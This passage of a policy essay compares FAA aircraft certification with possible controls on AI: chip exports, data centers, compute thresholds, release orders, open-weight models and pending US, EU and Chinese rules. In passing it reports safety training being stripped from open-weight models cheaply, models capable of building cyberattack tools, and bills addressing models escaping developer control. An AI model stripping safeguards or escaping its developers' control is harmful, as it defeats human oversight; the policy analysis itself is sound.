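A certificate is worth little if the government that issued it does not supervise its airlines. The FAA has rated other countries' supervision since 1992. According to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA assesses eight elements of a country's oversight, including its laws, its technical staff training and how it resolves safety concerns. Inspectors may visit an airline, but only to see how the government oversees it.

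Category 1 means a country meets ICAO standards. According to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024), this rating lets the country's airlines fly to the United States and codeshare with American airlines without limitation. In a codeshare, one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number.

Airlines from a Category 2 country can generally keep their existing services to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot put their flight numbers on those airlines' flights. Mexico's airlines faced these restrictions from 2021 to 2023. In April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh, and the authority shared by six Eastern Caribbean states, in Category 2.

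The ratings give airlines a reason to press their governments for better oversight. They can also hurt a well-run airline because of its government's failings. The European Union can instead ban an individual airline, as it did with Lion Air from 2007 to 2016.

All these rules have a limited reach. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* states that a rating applies only to flights to and from the United States and flights that carry an American airline's code. A manufacturer with enough customers elsewhere may not need the FAA's approval. China's C919 airliner began passenger service in 2023 with Chinese approval but without the FAA's. China is one of the few countries with a home market large enough to support a new airliner in this way.

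A government can use its recognition of foreign aircraft as leverage in trade disputes. Early in 2026, President Trump announced the "decertifying" of all aircraft made in Canada, although ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* notes that he had no direct legal mandate to do this. Decertification would have hurt American owners and airlines immediately, because 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft fly in the United States, about half of them Bombardier jets, according to Airways Magazine's *Visualized*.

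In August, days after trade talks between the United States and Canada collapsed, Trump claimed that Canada had refused for ten years to certify Gulfstream's jets in order to protect a Canadian competitor. The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) found the claim misleading. Ryan (2026), in *Trump Threatens Bombardier Sales Ban*, reports that Trump then threatened to ban Bombardier's sales in the United States unless it built aircraft there.

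Threats like these could weaken the FAA's influence. Other countries accept its decisions partly because they believe it bases them on safety. If they come to see certification as a trade weapon, they will have less reason to follow the FAA the next time it refuses to certify an aircraft, even if the refusal is justified.

### 6. A regulator with the knowledge and independence to refuse

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so Congress lets it delegate work to manufacturers' employees. These employees represent the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the rules, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them. The arrangement is more than 50 years old, and other countries have similar ones. It is reasonable in principle, since a manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best.

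In 2005 the FAA set up a system called Organization Designation Authorization. Previously, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new system let Boeing appoint and manage its own representatives, and Boeing's managers and advisers handled much of the representatives' communication with the FAA. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for a worried representative to reach someone there.

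Investigations of the 737 MAX found that the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks (32 percent) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87 percent). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to supervise about 1,500 Boeing representatives. That was roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

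The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in a report that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but many of its findings match those of an international panel of regulators. The panel found that the FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself and later delegated it to Boeing. According to the committee's report, if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have recognized that it could overpower the other flight controls.

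Which work the FAA delegates matters more than how much it delegates. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and much of that was presumably routine. The FAA could safely delegate most of its work if it reviewed the new and dangerous parts of a design itself, but it has to understand the design well enough to identify those parts.

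Boeing's representatives were also under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. One representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data two years before those problems contributed to the first crash. The representative did not pass these concerns to the FAA.

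Ending delegation would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, as they did in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of those invited responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

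FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve, according to Good Morning America. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, which supports Dickson's view that the system usually worked. But that record covers mostly older designs, so it is weaker evidence of how well the FAA could assess a new system like MCAS.

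In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must approve the people a manufacturer chooses to act for the agency in design work. The manufacturer's managers may not interfere with these representatives, who can contact the FAA directly. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to that system. This requirement addresses the mistaken assumption about pilots' reaction times on the MAX.

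The FAA's review of the MAX 7 suggests the agency has changed its practice. Before approving the aircraft in August 2026, the FAA itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also required a redesign of the engine anti-ice system, because the original design could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's judgment of American aircraft. After the second MAX crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. European and Canadian regulators then flew their own tests of the modified MAX. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, Europe and Canada in January 2021 and China in December 2021.

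A separate foreign review is the closest thing in this system to an independent check, since the reviewers do not answer to the FAA's managers or to Congress. A manufacturer that persuades the FAA too easily may still lose important markets if foreign reviewers object. The second review does repeat some of the FAA's work, and it can delay a good aircraft.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In May 2025, it renewed for three years Boeing's broader authority to do certification work. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some of these aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA reported that it and Boeing had made comparable findings about production quality, and it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787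 aircraft from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Alternating the weeks was a good idea because the FAA could compare Boeing's inspections with its own. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave when it does every inspection itself. The FAA plans to use the time it saves to look for problems earlier in production. That could improve safety, provided the agency still rechecks enough finished aircraft to notice if Boeing's standards slip.

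### What the law created

Technology and economics explain much of the first condition. Airliners are large, expensive to develop and dependent on airports, so they have few makers and are easy to find. Aircraft were already easy to see before 1926, when federal law first regulated American aviation, so their visibility made regulation practical but did not itself give anyone the power to refuse them.

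Congress and the FAA created the successive permissions, and they gave refusal serious consequences by prohibiting flight without a certificate. Engineers can measure how an aircraft climbs, but the law makes the manufacturer run the tests and report the results. Similarly, a destination country has leverage because international flights have to land, but treaties and national rules determine how it may use that leverage.

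The regulator's knowledge and independence depend almost entirely on political choices about staffing, pay and delegation. Governments can lose both without changing any safety standard, as the FAA's experience with the MAX shows. A legislature could copy aviation's permissions and penalties in another industry and fund a capable regulator, but it could not easily make that industry's products as visible or as simple to test as aircraft.

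## Where AI developers could be made to seek permission

An AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data. Anyone with the file can copy it and send it abroad within hours, and it doesn't have to pass through anything like an airport, where a regulator can stop an airliner. A regulator might therefore do better to look for a point of control elsewhere between the chips that train a model and the people who use it.

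The table gives rough judgments of how well six candidates meet the conditions that make the FAA's refusals effective. It leaves out one condition, the need for several successive permissions, because a government could meet it by using more than one candidate.

| Candidate | Few makers, visible product | Test hard to game | Refusal costs the market | Hard to escape | What the regulator must understand |
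|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture and export | Yes | Yes, for chip performance | Yes, for chip sellers | Partly | Chips and trade |
| Data centers and cloud services | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Customers and their computing |
| Training above a compute threshold | Only with the developer's records | Partly | Yes | Less each year | Training methods |
| Release of a model | Yes, if the developer hosts it | Not yet | Yes, if the developer hosts it | No, if others can download it | Model behavior |
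| Use in regulated sectors | Yes | Often | Only in that sector | Yes, within the sector | The sector's own risks |
| Government purchasing | Yes | Depends on the contract | Only government sales | No | The government's own needs |

### Chips

Developers train large models on thousands of specialized chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can control compute more easily than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with limited capacity. Its owner can disconnect other users, and inspectors can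 count chips and measure their performance.

The chip industry had even fewer makers than the airliner industry. In early 2024 one company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centers. Controls on AI chips would not affect most other computing, since these chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022.

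A government that requires export licenses can see what kind of chip a company wants to sell, how many and to whom, and it can refuse the sale, but it cannot see what the buyer will train. The FAA would be in a similar position if it could block the sale of a jet engine but never inspected the airliner. A government can therefore use chip controls to keep computing power from a country or company it distrusts, but not to block that buyer's unsafe models while allowing its safe ones.

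Buyers can also get around the controls. By early 2024 some were already trying to smuggle chips into China, use chips that fell just outside the limits or rent computing power from cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues expected others to use larger numbers of weaker chips, and warned that over time the controls could push China to build a chip supply chain without American involvement. Building one would be very difficult, but it would end the American government's influence over the chips it produced.

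The experience of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, suggests that the controls had limited effect by 2026. American companies generally need a license to sell to Zhipu because it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This account comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's select committee on China. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but the government's standards institute also called the model the most capable yet at cyber tasks among models that anyone can download.

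Chip controls may still have had some effect, since Zhipu might have caught up sooner or in more areas without them. Zhipu may also have needed less computing power if it used the answers of American models. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect such answers and reproduce the models' abilities, which export controls on chips cannot stop.

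### Data centers and cloud companies

A large data center, like an airport, is hard to hide because it can cover several football fields and needs a great deal of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and how they are connected. A government could require cloud companies to report their largest customers and to cut off any developer that lacked permission to train a model.

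An inspector outside a data center, however, cannot tell whether it is being used to train a model, run a finished one or do something unrelated to AI. The owner would have to monitor and report what its customers do, which raises privacy concerns. A developer could also rent computing power in another country or divide the work among several sites.

A rule based on the size of a single site is especially easy to avoid. In 2023 an American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center. Chips usually run well below their maximum speed during training. At 30 percent of that speed, a cluster just under the limit could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A developer could also split the work between two sites, each with half that capacity, and finish in the same time if the clusters worked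 together efficiently.

The comparison with airports also fails once training ends. An airliner needs an airport for every flight, but a copy of a trained model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Data centers are therefore a better place to control the training of large models than their later use.

### A threshold that shrinks

A regulator could instead require permission for any training run above a certain amount of compute. The 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, and California's AI safety law uses the same figure. A compute threshold is easy to write into law and spares small developers, but it goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

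Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one scale of ability and used it to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient. Their estimate is about sixfold a year. If a given level of ability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C}{6^{t}}$$

The next table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations. It also shows how many Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would be needed to train the model in a year, and what renting them would cost. It uses Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about the chip's speed, utilization (30 percent) and rental price ($5.60 an hour).

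| Years later | Operations for the same ability | H100 chips running for a year | Cost at early 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,700 | $520 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,800 | $87 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 300 | $15 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 50 | $2.4 million |

Sastry and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at $100 million or more, but their own assumptions give about five times as much. The lower figure matches the smaller run they cite for GPT-4. Either way, the cost falls quickly. Smuggling also becomes easier, because after two years a smuggler would need 300 chips instead of almost 11,000. Newer chips would reduce the number further.

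The sixfold rate is an average, and progress in any one year could be faster or slower. But the threshold of 10²⁶ was already missing important models by 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had generally been too high, which shows that the compute used in a training run is much harder for outsiders to observe than the number of engines on an airliner.

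In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because if 10²⁶ operations are enough for a leading model, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could soon train dangerous ones. Another user pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold.

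Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At a sixfold rate of improvement, though, a threshold ten times lower makes up for only about 15 months of progress:

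$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.29 \text{ years}$$

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks associated leading models with about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. Kaplan's disclosure four days later makes that figure look too high for most of Anthropic's models. The concern about small developers is reasonable, but Anthropic's proposal applies only to large ones. A run of 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $52 million at early 2024 prices, more than most small companies could spend on one model.

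A regulator could reduce the problem by lowering the threshold every year. Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing such limits at least annually. The regulator could also measure what training achieves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would not go out of date just because training became cheaper. But Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

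### Why compute is still scarce

Greater efficiency also helps the leading developers, who use it to train better models instead of saving money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If its computing power grows fourfold a year and its efficiency sixfold, its effective resources grow 24-fold. A competitor with a fixed budget gets only the sixfold improvement and falls further behind.

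This supports a distinction that Sastry and colleagues drew in 2024 between the compute needed for any particular ability, which falls over time, and the compute needed to have the best model, which rises. Regulators could therefore lose control of older abilities and still regulate the few companies developing the newest ones.

Efficiency also determines how long a lead lasts. If everyone has access to the same methods, a developer with a fraction 1/*k* of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model after

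$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 6} \text{ years}$$

With a hundredth of the compute, catching up would take about two and a half years. On cyber tasks, Zhipu seems to have taken five months to match Mythos Preview. By this formula, it would have needed almost half of Anthropic's compute to do that through efficiency alone. It may have had that much, but it could also have saved time by copying the answers of American models or by concentrating on cyber tasks.

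A regulator that looks only at the final training run would miss most of the computing that goes into research, so a company's total compute might be a better measure. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in late 2026, so a $520 million training run would be only 1.3 percent of its annual spending. Much of the rest probably pays for serving customers and for experiments.

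Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the total compute a company uses to make its models more capable. Companies could use the rest of their compute for safety research and for serving customers. Because this gives them a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work, Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases against the limit. A regulator would need access to a company's internal records to enforce the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute, and says that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check this from inside the company, though for now that access depends on Anthropic's consent.

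### Stopping a release

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could stop a model after release. Anthropic had just made Claude Fable 5 widely available as a limited version of the more powerful Mythos 5, which only selected users could access. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

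The order worked because people used Fable through servers that Anthropic controlled, so the government had to instruct only one company. Anthropic lost sales of its newest product until the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. The FAA can similarly ground a whole aircraft type with one order that every operator must obey, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019.

But the government had no published test for Anthropic to pass, whereas the FAA must approve an airliner that meets its published standards. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order did not specify the national security concerns behind it. Anthropic said "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but through a transparent process set out in law. Ten days before the order, President Trump had created a voluntary process for vetting the most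 advanced models for up to a month before release.

The resolution of the dispute also differed from aviation certification. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity. These promises may be useful, but they concern Anthropic's future conduct and do not establish whether Fable was safe on June 12. *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that two policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, objected to the government's escalating intervention. Because the government stated no reason, outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to a real danger.

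A developer could avoid a release rule by using its best model only inside the company. Sastry and colleagues argue that this could sometimes be more dangerous, because an internal model may have easier access to private code and to its own weights. A developer could also describe a new model as an update to an approved one, much as Boeing certified the MAX as a change to the 737. Publishing the weights is the most effective way to avoid later control.

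### Models anyone can download

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut off those copies. If the American government ordered Alibaba to withdraw its Qwen models, Airbnb's versions would keep working because the company runs them itself on servers in the United States. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures indicate little about how widely businesses use these models.

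The House Homeland Security Committee compares the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace Chinese equipment. Models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. But they may be easier to replace than equipment on thousands of cell towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

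Safeguards are easy to remove once a model's weights are published. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and a single chip. The House committees estimate that a few thousand dollars of compute would do the same for Zhipu's model. A regulator would therefore have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards. It would also have to judge correctly before publication, because it could not withdraw the model afterward, whereas the FAA could still ground the 737 MAX after approving it by mistake.

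A government can forbid developers in its own country to publish a model, but a foreign developer can publish it anyway. An airliner approved under lenient foreign rules still needs permission to enter the United States, but people there can download a foreign model over the internet. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models. Nvidia, which had a commercial reason to object because it sells chips to the companies that run these models, organized an open letter against the limits. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and would face less competition if others could not release them.

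### Controlling the users

A government that cannot stop a developer from publishing a model can still regulate some of the model's users. Banks, hospitals and airlines already need permission to operate. Their regulators can require tests of an AI system before a licensed organization uses it, much as the FAA's operating rules required airlines to fit TCAS II. If enough customers need an approved system, developers have a reason to build one, but a developer that dislikes the requirements can sell to other industries.

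This approach protects people from a licensed organization's mistakes, but it does much less against an attacker. In September and October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. Even if a banking regulator had banned every bank in the country from using that model, the attacker could still have used it.

A government can also set conditions for what it buys. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) covers the House committees' report, which recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. Such a rule could affect many companies, because contractors may not want to maintain separate systems for the government and other customers. It would be hard to enforce if contractors unknowingly bought products containing renamed Chinese models.

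Purchasing power gives a government leverage only over companies that want its business, and officials can use that leverage for reasons unrelated to safety. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June export order. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, connects the two events and reports that the government had not given Anthropic its reasons when it lifted the order. The sequence makes it harder to judge whether the government acted on technical grounds, though it does not prove that one event caused the other.

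### Whether a few developers are enough

No single point of control over AI comes close to the one in aviation, but a regulator may not need to control every model. New dangerous abilities usually appear first at companies with a great deal of compute. There are few of these companies, their data centers are visible, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers. A government could require only these companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

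This would give other people time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues argue that society should use the compute it can govern to build defenses before the same abilities spread to computers it cannot govern. A Zhipu model comparable to Mythos Preview at cyberattacks came about five months after it. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, and even a month of vetting would leave them four.

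The approach works less well for a danger that nobody can fix within a few months. It also depends on the leading developers being in countries that enforce the rule. If American companies wait for approval and Chinese companies do not, each month of delay shortens the American lead by up to a month. The Chinese government could impose a similar requirement on its own developers, and it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. If it acted before the developers published the weights, it would block a way around the rule that American law cannot block alone.

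## Laws and proposals that would require approval of AI models

By early December 2026, no law in the United States required developers to get approval before training or releasing an AI model. Several governments had adopted weaker rules, and China had come closest to an approval system.

These rules impose four kinds of duty. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish information, such as how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. A registration rule requires the developer to give a regulator information about itself or its model. Under conformity assessment, the developer or someone else may check the product against written requirements, and this must happen before it goes on sale. Under prior approval, the developer cannot proceed until a regulator agrees.

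A law can also let a regulator block a dangerous model without making every developer wait for approval. Models then go on sale unless the regulator objects, so an overworked regulator lets dangerous ones through. If the law requires approval instead, every model stays off the market until the regulator acts, and overwork delays the safe ones. American drug law has used both systems. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people because its maker had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. Congress then required evidence that new drugs were safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to object, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models. From 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, a new drug needed the agency's approval.

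### Laws already passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Its main duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. TechBriefly (2025) reports that they must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about severe incidents, and that the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes in late 2026. California can penalize a developer for breaking its published commitments, but the developer chooses those commitments, and the state cannot stop a release.

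An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused on transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers must register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit might show that a developer ignored its own framework, but a model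 released just after one audit could be in use for a year before the next.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not have to wait for the Commission's approval. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to examine a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, much more than California's penalty.

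Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, need a conformity assessment before sale. This checks them against requirements that include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body has to check some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The Act leaves AI in aircraft to aviation safety law. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

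China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any company whose public service could influence public opinion. In practice, officials test and register a service before it launches, so the requirement amounts to prior approval. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the company samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it is forbidden to answer. The tests mainly cover political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

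More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024, so a government can evidently run an approval system for hundreds of AI products if it accepts a fairly simple test. But a test that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 would offer little protection where one bad answer could cause a disaster. The measures also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a true approval rule in September 2025. Their bill would bar developers from selling an advanced AI system until it met safety criteria in a testing program run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. The department would also recommend certification procedures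 and licensing requirements to Congress based on the test results, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The bill went to committee.

The next major attempt was much less strict. In June 2026, days after President Trump set up voluntary reviews of new models, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. In July they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act's main requirements, including independent audits and incident reports. The requirements vary with the size of the developer. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the bill would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances,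 and would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure.

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

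Three stronger proposals appeared in November and December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also covers risks from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor without human help. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

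*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would license models, requiring developers to get approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan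 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, reaching a given level of ability will take about a fifteenth as much computing by then. The sponsors could shorten the wait by starting with the few largest developers. None of the three proposals had passed by early December, and any not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

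Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the account of Politico, which obtained the draft. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

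*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The main problem is that the government would have to prove that a disaster was imminent. In aviation, Boeing must show that an airliner meets the standards, and the FAA doesn't need to predict a crash to withhold approval. If a model had a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but a court might not consider the danger imminent. A high bar protects developers from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but published standards and a right of appeal would also protect them, without requiring the government to prove an imminent disaster.

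The executive branch has moved toward approval without a statute. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. In California, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended in November letting the state limit recursive self-improvement and issue emergency shutdown orders. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

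| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | If the authority does nothing | Who checks the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Passed | Developer can release | Developer, plus annual auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Developer can release | Developer, though the Commission may examine it |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Passed, with a delay proposed | Provider can sell after the required assessment | Provider, or an outside body for some systems |
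| China's interim measures | In force | Company cannot launch a public service | Company and officials |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sent to committee in 2025 | Developer cannot release | Department of Energy program |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Developer can release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer probably cannot release, since testing comes first | Government evaluators |
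| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Developer cannot release | Independent organizations |

### Proposals modeled on aviation

The idea of licensing AI models is older than any of these bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons to regulate the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. The paper proposed that governments develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance. One option for enforcement was to license the release of a model, and perhaps its development too. The paper also warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation.

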